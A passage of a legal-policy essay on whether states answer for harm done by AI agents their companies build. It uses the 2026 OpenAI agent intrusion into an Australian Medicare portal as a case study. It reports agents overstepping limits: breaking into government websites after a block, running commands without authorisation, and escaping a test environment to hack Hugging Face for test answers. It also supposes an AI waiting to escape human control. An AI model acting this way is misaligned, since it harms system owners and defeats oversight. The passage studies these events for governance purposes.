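| B | Firm modifies the model and runs it online | Training records, customer accounts, users' instructions | The firm's customer committed the crime, and nobody had warned B |
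| C | Criminal carries out the attack | Devices, payment records, police files | The police could not have identified the criminal in time |
| D | Hospitals suffer the damage | Network logs, copies of infected machines, repair bills | Poor security at the hospitals may have added to the loss |

The claim against A is the weakest. D would have to show that A should have required more testing or stopped the release, and that doing so would have kept the criminal from getting a comparable tool. A could reply that another model would have worked just as well, and that the firm's changes and the criminal's choices were the real causes.

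That last argument is only a partial answer. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state using AI in its own cyber operations should expect well-known forms of tampering, so these do not normally break the chain of causation, though very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. By the same reasoning, a regulator in A should expect people to strip safeguards from a model that anyone can download. But Marques is writing about states that deploy a system themselves, and a court could be less demanding of a state that only failed to regulate one.

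D would have a better claim against B if it had warned B's government while the service was still running. B could then have ordered the firm to close the account, and D could use the firm's logs to show how much damage followed the warning. The warning would not help D's claim if the criminal had downloaded the modified model and run it on a private computer. The claim against C depends on whether its police knew about the criminal and ignored him, as they might if the gang attacked only foreigners.

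A government is not automatically excused because the harm had other causes, as the ICJ held about Uganda in the Congo case. However, D would still have to prove how each government's failure contributed, using records from countries with strong reasons to keep them private. It could request the records through police cooperation, but logs might be deleted before anyone answered. D's own logs could show how the attack unfolded, but not what officials in A, B or C knew about it.

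### Whether disclosure would make proof easier

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. A dated report would help prove the source of the harm and the government's knowledge of it, much as Albania's diplomatic notes helped Britain.

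Companies' voluntary disclosures can help too. In a case like the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government system, the developer's logs could show which instructions the agent received and when staff noticed. If a company had earlier published test results describing the same behaviour, its government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

But these reports go to regulators, who may keep them confidential, and the injured state has no automatic right to see them. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests. Its definition of a critical incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover a case where an agent only deleted a port's records.

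Reporting rules also give governments a reason not to collect reports, since reports give future claimants evidence that the government knew of a danger, and without them it can more easily plead ignorance. The test of what a government ought to have known reduces this advantage, and courts could reduce it further by drawing conclusions from a refusal to explain. *Corfu Channel* gives some support for that approach. The court held that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply say that it does not know what happened, and may have to describe how it used its means of finding out.

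## What did Australia do when an OpenAI agent broke into a government system?

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026). It closely resembles the port example, since a private company's agent entered a foreign government's computers during an internal task without anyone telling it to. OpenAI also admitted what its agent had done, which gave Australia an advantage that few injured states have.

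### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products to look into public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

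| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal early in the morning, when it is still 18 June in the United States |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, but they do not discuss the breach |
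| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts Australia's cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces it in New York |
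| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review of the incident |

The detail about the 1 September meeting comes from Guardian Australia's reporting, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarises in its article *Culmea ironiei*.

At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited because it wanted to learn more of the facts. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it should give notice even with only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. Australia therefore depended on OpenAI, which had caused the harm, for proof of where it came from.

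In the email, OpenAI said that its model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. However, Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists source code and credentials among what the model retrieved. If that list is right, the intrusion was more serious than the email suggested, because credentials can let an intruder return.

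The government consistently described the damage as small. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" on the day of the announcement, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese still called the direct effects minor in November, but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. In September, ministers thought the agent had looked only at public information on three other Australian sites. But by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

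### To whom did Australia complain?

Albanese said he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern" to Altman and had objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference* transcript, 2026). He set up a taskforce of Australian agencies, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and promised to take advice on whether to involve the police. His opening statement did not mention the US government.

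The Associated Press account of the announcement, in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), does not mention a protest to Washington or a claim that the United States was responsible. Neither does the Reuters account of the November measures in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Australia may still have raised the matter privately, as allies often do.

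Albanese raised the breach in general terms at the UN General Assembly, saying that it was unacceptable and showed the need for standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that Australia had already joined more than 20 other countries, led by Finland and Norway, in calling for control of the most advanced models. These statements did not invoke American responsibility, because they did not accuse the United States of breaking a duty or ask it for a remedy. President Trump used his own UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down, according to FBC News, a Fijian broadcaster.

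OpenAI faced more pressure than Washington did, but not from prosecutors. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry in writing that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of news reports. The article also states that the agent had broken no current law. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges, he did not answer directly.

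Instead, the government turned to new rules for companies. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post, describes several of the review's recommendations and the duties the government is considering. Developers would have to notify Australia of incidents quickly, let outsiders evaluate their models, and keep security controls in place both during development and after release. The review also suggested legal protections to encourage companies to report near misses, which are incidents that cause little damage but reveal a much larger risk.

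One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The company's duty would resemble the due diligence that states owe one another, but Australia could enforce it without accusing another government. The offence is only an option so far, and the government has not published the full review.

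It is unclear how well such rules would work against a foreign developer. The agent was an internal model, so Australia could not have prevented the breach by keeping a product off its market. An Australian regulator could fine a company that wanted to do business in the country, but would have much less influence over one that did not. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that, for now, they can choose whether to tell a victim.

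### Could Australia have brought a claim against the United States?

OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that any US agency directed the agent. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would therefore have had to argue that the US government failed to supervise OpenAI with reasonable care.

Australia would have had no obvious court in which to bring a claim against the United States. The United States has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the treaties discussed earlier covers a break-in at an Australian statistics website. The United States would therefore have had to agree to the case. It had little reason to, since it denies that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. Australia could still have invoked American responsibility in a diplomatic note without going to court.

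The next problem is what US officials knew before June. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare intrusion only in August, and the company disclosed another major incident, an attack by its models on the AI platform Hugging Face, in July. One relevant event came earlier, in the spring, when OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Reuters published this only in September, and the Sputnik article does not suggest that anyone told the US government in the spring.

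Australia could argue instead that the US government ought to have known. An agent that can use the internet and is rewarded for finding an answer might well try to get around a block, and the US government was well placed to ask OpenAI how it tested for this. That is a reasonable argument about the general risk, but it is much weaker as proof that US officials should have foreseen a break-in at a foreign government's website.

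Before June, the United States could have required developers to restrict internet access for models without full safeguards, monitor what their agents did online, and report break-ins promptly. Ordinary government inspections would probably not have been enough. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for incidents, with its own models helping to review roughly 50 petabytes of data. Requiring the company to do this search earlier would have been more practical than sending inspectors to do it.

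The US government could answer that few other governments required such measures at the time. Australia did not, and Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times after the breach that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". US lawyers would also point to the portal's weak security. Marles had said the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", and Australia's systems had failed to detect the intrusion. These weaknesses would make it harder to argue that better American supervision was the obvious way to prevent the loss, though they would not excuse a careless US government.

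Even if Australia had proved carelessness, it would have struggled to show significant harm. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since made it public. He and Albanese described the incident as minor to reassure Australians, but the United States could quote them in its defence. Australia's best reply would be that unauthorised entry into a government computer is serious whatever the agent finds. That argument might succeed if a US agency had carried out the intrusion, but it is less likely to succeed in a claim about careless supervision, where the damage matters more.

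Australia would also have had little money to recover. It paid for a forensic investigation, closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. But the *Trail Smelter* tribunal refused to reimburse the American government for its investigations, and the United States could argue that the move was an upgrade the outdated website needed anyway.

An assurance of non-repetition would have helped Australia more. The US government could have promised, for example, to require American developers to warn foreign governments within days of discovering a break-in. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents. But a company's apology does not commit its home government, and OpenAI's promises would not bind its competitors.

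### What would change if it happened again?

Suppose another of OpenAI's internal agents breaks into an Australian government system in 2027. Australia would have a much better argument that the United States knew of the danger, because by then Washington would have had OpenAI's public admissions, Albanese's speech to the UN, and news of intrusions into its own systems. FBC News reports that agents had also entered the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

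This notice might not satisfy the UN experts' narrower wording on cyber operations, because the US government could know about an intrusion in 2026 without knowing that another had begun in 2027. It could be enough under the test in *Bosnian Genocide*, but Australia would have to persuade judges to apply that test to a harm far less serious than genocide.

A written warning to the US government would therefore have been useful even if Australia never intended to sue over the first breach. Australia could have described how the agent got in, named the measures it expected and asked for a reply. Complaining to Altman was not a substitute, because a warning to a company is not automatically a warning to its government. If Australia later requires developers by law to report incidents to a regulator, the government could forward the reports to US officials and would then have a dated record of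 what they had received.

Australia would also find it easier to identify what the United States had failed to do. If the United States had still not required companies to report break-ins, Australia could point to a simple measure that the companies had said they would accept. The United States might reply that OpenAI had already changed its practices. The company had announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents, and Kwon said it had substantially increased the share of its computing power used to improve its models' alignment. Waiting a few months to see whether voluntary changes worked might count as reasonable care, especially if officials checked the results. Waiting would be harder to defend if nobody had checked, or if the second agent belonged to a company that had made no such commitments.

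None of this would give Australia a court to hear its claim or make a small loss significant. If the second agent copied another set of health statistics, Australia would have better evidence but still little reason to bring a claim. If it deleted hospital records and surgeons had to cancel operations, the claim would look more like *Alabama*, although the warnings Britain received about that ship were far more specific than general knowledge that AI agents sometimes break into websites.

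### Did Australia avoid a claim, or was there too little to claim for?

Australia's response fits the silence view, which holds that injured states choose not to pursue breaches. Australia knew which company was responsible, the company had admitted it, and Albanese was angry enough to raise the breach at the UN. Yet all the measures he announced concerned the company or Australia's own laws and agencies. He had reasons to avoid a dispute with Washington, which had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. His government also wants to attract AI investment, and HeadTopics reports that some people see Australia as a possible second location for training the most advanced models. If Australia hosts such training, a rule that makes governments answer for their AI companies could be used against it, much as Britain feared that a claim over Chernobyl would encourage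 claims over acid rain.

However, even a government willing to bring a claim might have responded the same way, because the loss was so small. No personal data is known to have leaked, the portal was easy to replace, and there is no public evidence that US officials had ignored a warning. Australia also obtained an apology, a technical briefing and a promise of faster notice without accusing anyone of breaking international law. A claim would have cost more than the damage and added to an existing quarrel with an ally.

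The size of the loss explains the lack of a lawsuit well enough. It doesn't explain the lack of a public protest to Washington as well, since a diplomatic note takes little effort and would have helped with a later claim. The missing protest gives the silence view only a little support, because Australia may have sent a note in private. A better test would be an intrusion that did serious damage after the victim had warned the developer's home government in writing.

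## Can a rare, late penalty deter a government, and what if the harm cannot be undone?

A government that supervises AI developers loosely saves money and trouble immediately, while the harm it risks abroad may never happen. Economists who study deterrence compare that saving with the penalty the government can expect. The penalty depends on how much lax supervision raises the chance of harm, how likely a court is to hold the state responsible, how much the state would pay, and how long payment would take:

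Expected penalty = added chance of harm × chance of being held responsible × sum paid ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years of delay

Suppose lax oversight adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance that an AI system will do $100 billion of damage in other countries. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative figure | Result for each year of lax oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a $100 billion disaster | 2 percentage points | $2 billion of expected harm |
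| Chance of an adverse award | 5% | $100 million |
| Share of the loss awarded | 10% | $10 million |
| Delay | 15 years at 4% a year | About $5.6 million |

The 5% is probably too high for a host state that has accepted no court's jurisdiction in advance. The other assumptions are in line with past cases. Congo recovered less than 10% of what it claimed in *Armed Activities*, as did the United States in *Trail Smelter*, and Congo waited more than 22 years for the court to set the amount.

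The expected penalty is about 0.3% of the expected harm. If proper supervision cost $200 million a year, it would prevent $2 billion in expected damage, but a government that cared only about the legal penalty would still save about $194 million a year by neglecting it.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| No change | $5.6 million |
| Award after 3 years instead of 15 | $8.9 million |
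| 50% chance of an adverse award instead of 5% | $56 million |
| Full compensation instead of 10% | $56 million |
| All three changes | $889 million |

Delay weakens deterrence least here, and a court could cancel its effect by adding interest. The low chance of an award and the small share of the loss it covers weaken deterrence much more. If courts could fix both, the penalty would justify spending $200 million on supervision even with a 15-year wait.

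These figures may slightly understate the threat, because due diligence is a standard of care. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 1% with proper supervision and 3% without it. If a state had to pay for any disaster, however careful it had been, proper supervision would cut its expected yearly bill from $8.3 million to $2.8 million. Under a due diligence standard, proper supervision would cut the bill to zero, because a careful state owes nothing. This extra incentive disappears if the court awards only the loss that better supervision would have prevented.

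### Why courts cannot simply raise the award

The standard remedy for a rarely imposed penalty is a larger one. In *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, Posner and Sykes (2006) give the example of a company whose employee causes harm. If victims can trace the harm to the company only half the time, a court can double the damages in those cases so that the company pays for the full harm on average. In the AI example, the award would have to be $3.6 trillion, or 36 times the damage, because only one disaster in 20 leads to an award and the delay removes almost half of its value.

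The law of state responsibility does not allow a court to double an award to make up for cases that escape, because the ILC's 2001 articles limit compensation to actual loss and do not provide for punitive damages. Posner and Sykes would not call the doubled award punitive, given its purpose. But the extra money would be for harms that never reached a court, so the claimant would still receive more than it had lost, and the articles rule that out whatever the purpose.

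Changing the rule might even make the problem worse. A state, unlike an ordinary company, can usually choose whether a court may hear a claim against it. Governments that expected trillion-dollar awards would withdraw their consent to jurisdiction, and the 5% chance of an award would fall towards zero.

Economists also worry about penalties that are too large. Posner and Sykes oppose awards above the expected cost of the harm because such awards lead to wasteful precautions and discourage useful activity. In *Efficient Breach of International Law*, they also argue that some violations are economically desirable. The lax oversight in the example would not be one of them, since it saves $200 million but imposes $2 billion of expected harm on others.

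### States as defendants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control accidents. He identified four considerations: whether regulators or private parties know more about a risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

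He was writing about private parties, but the same considerations apply to states. Knowledge and running costs favour holding states responsible after the event, since the US government can learn more about its developers than an international inspector could, and a court has little to do in years without a disaster. The chances that a state cannot pay or is never sued count heavily against this approach. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that liability produces too little care when victims may not sue or injurers may be unable to pay. Regulation also fell short in his model, because regulators know too little about each risk, which is a reason to use both.

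A company worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, even if it causes a $100 billion disaster. The United States could pay $100 billion, but it can refuse to let a court decide whether it should. This weakens deterrence in much the same way as being unable to pay, because the amount it can expect to pay stays small however large the damage.

Posner and Sykes compare a state's responsibility for its citizens to an employer's liability for its staff. In their view, the case for holding the state responsible is strong only when it can monitor its citizens at reasonable cost and the threat of suing them directly would not deter them enough. They defend the award in *Janes* on this basis, because a killer who expects the police to do nothing has less to fear. They also suggest it may be best to hold an employer liable only if it failed to set and enforce a policy against the harmful acts,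 a standard close to due diligence.

States that host AI developers meet these conditions fairly well. The leading developers are few and easy to find, and their government can inspect them. A lawsuit against a developer might deter it from causing moderate harm, but not from risking a disaster larger than it could pay for. Insurance would not cover much of the shortfall. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of another AI insurer said that cover worth billions for such liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

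But a government's response to a penalty is harder to predict than a company's. Governments do not maximise profit, and voters can remove them only at elections, where a foreign claim is one issue among many, including jobs and taxes. Posner and Sykes still expect money to matter, because ministers cannot spend money paid to foreigners on people who might vote for them. They are less sure that public agencies respond to liability in the cost-saving way companies do. They call that idea an "optimistic conjecture" and knew of no empirical research supporting it.

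Officials' short terms of office weaken the threat further. If an award comes after 15 years, the minister who decided not to hire inspectors will probably have left, and a successor will have to find the money. Uganda was an exception, because Yoweri Museveni was president both when its troops entered Congo in the 1990s and when it made its first payment in 2022, but this did not keep his army out of Congo. Posner and Sykes think authoritarian governments may police their officials even better than democracies do when senior leaders want them to, but there may be nobody to restrain the leaders.

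Damage to a state's reputation can follow within days and does not require a court. Posner and Sykes point out that officials who want to negotiate new agreements need other states to trust them to keep those agreements. In the example, supervision would be worth $200 million a year if a disaster was certain to cost the government $10 billion in lost trade and cooperation. A loss of that size is easier to imagine than an award of $3.6 trillion. However, other governments have to notice a breach and care about it. A state that has always denied owing a duty breaks no promise when it ignores that duty. An ally with other interests at stake may also say nothing in public, as Australia did.

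### When nobody is left to sue

In the example, money could compensate for the disaster, but some harms are permanent, and the worst could also destroy the courts.

| Kind of harm | Example | Could money repair it? | Could the state still face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | An agent deletes a port's records | Mostly | Yes |
| Irreversible but survivable | An AI-run attack on hospitals kills 10,000 people | No | Yes |
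| So great that no claimant, court or solvent payer remains | Human extinction, or the collapse of governments everywhere | No | No |

A government that expects to pay compensation after a disaster has a reason to prevent it, even if the money could not undo the harm. The ICJ ordered Uganda to pay for deaths in Ituri, although no payment could bring back the people who died. Criminal law relies on the same reasoning when it punishes murder, since a prison sentence cannot bring back the victim either.

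Courts may put a low price on harm that is irreversible but survivable. Congo's $225 million for harm to people also covered injury, rape and displacement. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would have come to at most $22,500 for each one, on the court's lowest estimate of the toll. American agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If courts priced deaths as they did in Congo's case, a government might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to prevent them.

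In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, called some harms "practically non-compensable" because victims could not sue or could not collect damages. His examples included human extinction, disruption so severe that courts stop working, and losses too large to insure, such as a million deaths.

Paying compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt almost any company, but a state can raise taxes. At $10 million a death, the bill would be $10 trillion, roughly two years of US federal revenue. A large state could pay that over several decades, so the threat of liability could in principle still deter it. But after human extinction nobody could make a claim, and ministers know this in advance. The legal penalty they can expect for risking extinction is therefore zero, even if their state has accepted every court's jurisdiction.

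### The host state's own losses

A government may take precautions to protect its own country. If the disaster in the example also did $50 billion of damage at home, lax oversight would cost the host state an expected $1 billion a year, about 180 times the legal penalty. That would be more than enough to justify spending $200 million on supervision. But if adequate supervision cost $1.5 billion, a government that counted only its own losses would refuse, even though the world as a whole would save $3 billion. State responsibility would have to provide the remaining $500 million of incentive, far more than the $5.6 million penalty.

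The lack of a court matters less for extinction than the third row of the table suggests, because a government's leaders would die with everyone else. A government that considered only its own citizens would still undercount the loss. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would ignore about 96% of the deaths. But its own population is more than 300 million, and protecting them would justify very large precautions if its leaders believed the danger was real.

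Competition can make those precautions look pointless. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that slowing down would be sensible, but describes a perennial objection that if only the United States stopped, the danger might come instead from Chinese companies, which already build systems close to the frontier. Officials who accept this objection will think their own caution prevents less harm than the example assumes and has a greater downside, because it strengthens a rival's position.

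The objection is weaker against supervision than against a pause. A developer could keep working while inspectors checked its test environments, and reporting break-ins promptly would take little of its time. These measures would also reduce accidents involving American systems, whatever China did.

Public debate in Washington after the break-ins by AI agents focused on companies. The *Los Angeles Times* article "AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?" reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, opposed exempting AI developers from liability, while President Trump resisted calls for greater oversight. The article discusses lawsuits and criminal investigations but mentions no official worried about what the United States might owe other countries.

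### Charging for near misses

The case for liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to find and fix dangers before they release a system (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). That reason disappears when a disaster would cost more than a company could pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes to restore it by making companies pay for near misses. If an AI system does limited damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

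Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that reveals, in a minor incident, goals its developers did not intend. Its developers would probably reprogram it or shut it down. A system that better understood its situation might have waited for a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the minor incident, even though the company had also risked that escape.

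Suppose, again only for illustration, that each test of a certain kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each test then has an expected cost of $1 billion that the company would never have to pay. If one test in ten also leads to a small break-in, a court could make the company bear that cost on average by charging it $10 billion for each break-in. If only one test in 100 led to a break-in, the charge would have to be $100 billion, which might bankrupt the company. The proposal therefore works best for dangerous activities that often cause minor incidents.

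In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil applies the idea to the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to a test. They reached limited internal datasets and login credentials. OpenAI could easily pay for that loss, but the models could instead have attacked critical infrastructure. Weil accepts that the catastrophic risk may have been small, because the models seem to have been seeking only the answers. However, OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards, and once they escaped, only their narrow goal kept them from doing greater harm.

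American law does not yet make this easy. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) explains that Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless, because AI systems have no legal duties for which the company could answer. The article calls for three changes that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

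Critics disagree about how much lawsuits can achieve. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the role tort law could play before and after regulation exists. In Weil's summary, the paper gives tort law an important but secondary role, mostly filling gaps until regulators can act. He answers that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers gain from AI while other people bear much of the risk. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve public-good problems. One example would be safety research that helps every developer, since no single company captures its full value.

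A commenter on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, cites a large body of empirical research that casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions at all. The commenter also predicts that lawyers would stretch the definition of catastrophic harm to cover ordinary accidents. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, could hurt the people it is meant to protect if their own insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth.

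Posner and Sykes's objection to punitive damages is weaker here because the near-miss charge, much like their doubled award, in principle covers a real expected cost that the company would otherwise escape. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a small change in that estimate could change the charge by billions.

A heavy charge would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. If reporting the Medicare intrusion had exposed OpenAI to a $10 billion charge, the company might not have sent its email to Australia. The Australian review suggested legal protection for companies that report near misses. Penalties for concealment could partly offset the incentive to hide them, but only if someone had a good chance of discovering what a company had hidden.

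Such a charge would be very difficult to impose on states. An injured state can recover only its own loss, and the loss in a near miss is small by definition. Judges would also have to decide how much a government's lax supervision had added to a risk that a private company created. Governments would be very unlikely to consent to a court that could charge them billions for a minor incident.

Assurances of non-repetition are a partial substitute because they do not have to match the size of the loss. After a near miss, an injured state could ask for inspections that reflect how bad the next incident might be. The host state could also adopt Weil's rule in its own courts and allow those courts to count risks to foreigners. That would put pressure on the developer without requiring any state to accept an international court's jurisdiction, and the host government could cite it as evidence that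 it had taken care.

### When governments did change their conduct

The legal penalty in the example is too small to affect a government's choices, but governments tightened their controls after several of the disasters described earlier. It is harder to tell whether they feared being held responsible.

The prospect of paying compensation to other countries probably did not drive the Soviet Union's safety changes after Chernobyl. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type with more enriched fuel, extra neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems. The Soviet Union also joined the 1986 treaty on early warning, which requires states to report accidents but does not settle who pays for the damage. The government had little reason to expect that it would have to compensate foreigners, but it had strong domestic reasons to act. The accident had destroyed a reactor, contaminated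 Soviet farmland and forced the evacuation of more than 100,000 people.

Fear of being held responsible may have played a small part in the reforms after the Sandoz fire, since Switzerland had offered to discuss damage claims. In 1987 the Rhine countries adopted a programme to cut hazardous discharges and bring salmon back to the river by 2000. Switzerland introduced rules on major accidents in 1991. But the European Community also extended its accident rules to more chemical warehouses in 1988, when nobody was threatening its members with claims over the fire. The disaster and public anger about the dead river explain these reforms better than fear of a claim.

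The effect of a claim is much clearer at Trail. The company spent more than $10 million on capturing its waste sulphur, over 20 times the $428,000 that Canada owed in compensation. Compensation alone would not have justified that expense. But the Americans' demand that the damage stop also threatened the smelter's whole business, and the company could sell fertiliser made from the captured sulphur. Emissions rose again after the joint commission reported, and the tribunal later imposed limits that neither the company nor Canada could easily ignore. Those limits did more to control the smelter than the compensation, and they existed only because both governments had agreed to let a tribunal set them.

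Britain tightened its law on supplying ships for foreign wars in 1870, nine months before it agreed to arbitrate the American claims over the *Alabama* and two years before the award. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 had prohibited equipping or arming such ships, but did not clearly prohibit building ships that someone else would arm abroad. A royal commission recommended changes in 1868, and the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870 closed this gap and gave ministers clearer powers to detain suspicious ships.

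Fear of having to pay is only one possible explanation for the 1870 act. War between France and Prussia had broken out three weeks earlier, and Britain wanted to stay neutral. Britain also had a huge merchant fleet, so it would suffer badly if neutral shipyards built raiders for its enemies in a future war. A state that hosts AI developers could have a similar reason to restrain them, since AI agents from other states may one day enter its networks.

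The best evidence that a claim for compensation can prevent further harm comes from 1863. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, had already demanded compensation for the *Alabama*'s attacks when he complained that the ship's builder was constructing two ironclad warships. Britain detained them that autumn and bought them for its own navy the following year, so they never sailed for the Confederacy. Adams had also hinted at war, so ministers feared more than having to pay compensation. But they had already seen the damage that one ship from that builder could do, and both countries had survived it.

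## Can a state be held responsible before the harm happens?

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state can break it by regulating badly even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If state A lets a company test powerful AI agents without any checks, state B may be able to hold A responsible for the missing checks, and demand that A introduce them, before an agent does B any harm. This matters because the threat of having to pay compensation cannot deter a disaster that would leave nobody to claim it. It is also the best answer to the complaint that state responsibility always comes too late. Past rulings give strong support for holding a state responsible before harm occurs when it breaks duties such as assessing a risk or warning a neighbour, but only weak support when it fails to supervise a company properly.

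### Which early duties have courts enforced?

Under the ILC's 2001 articles on prevention, a careful government assesses the risk a hazardous activity poses to other countries and decides whether to authorise the activity. If the assessment reveals a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the states concerned and consults them about precautions. It also supervises the activity for as long as it continues.

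| Duty | What it could mean for AI | Has a court found a breach without proof of damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Test a model for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, over Costa Rica's border road (2015) |
| Authorise | Require a licence for risky trials | No well-known ruling on this duty alone |
| Notify | Warn states that an agent could affect | Yes, in *Pulp Mills* (2010), under a river treaty |
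| Consult | Discuss precautions before the trial starts | Yes, in *Pulp Mills*, under the same treaty |
| Supervise | Inspect developers and follow up reports | Only for failing to investigate suspects, in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), under a treaty on terrorism financing |

The ruling on environmental assessment matters most for AI because it did not depend on a special treaty. It came in Nicaragua's case about soil from the road beside the San Juan River. Costa Rica began building the road in December 2010, and more than 100 kilometres of it ran close to the water. Costa Rica declared an emergency over a territorial dispute with Nicaragua and exempted the road from its usual assessment. Nicaragua sued on 22 December 2011, relying on a regional treaty and the optional clause for jurisdiction, according to the case note *Costa Rica v Nicaragua*.

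The ICJ held Costa Rica responsible for building a road without first assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm (ICJ press release on *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, 2015). The court considered what Costa Rica should have recognised before work began. The road was long, ran close to the river and could affect protected wetlands, so Costa Rica had to assess the risk of significant harm. Studies done after construction started did not meet that duty. The court also rejected Costa Rica's argument that an emergency excused it from the assessment, partly because the road would take years to finish. A court might similarly reject a government's argument that a foreign rival's lead in AI justified waiving safety tests.

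Costa Rica's government was building the road itself, not supervising a private company, so the ruling is not among the nine decisions counted earlier. The duty also applies only when there is a risk of significant harm. In the same judgment, the court held that Nicaragua did not need to assess its dredging of the river, because the dredging posed no such risk to Costa Rica. In 2022 it rejected Chile's complaint that Bolivia had failed to give notice of works on a shared river, for the same reason.

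Nicaragua received only a declaration, almost four years after it sued. The court refused to order anything more because the missing assessment no longer affected Nicaragua's rights. A state can break a preventive duty long before any damage occurs, but a court may take years to rule that it did.

### Does prevention limit a dangerous technology, or only its side effects?

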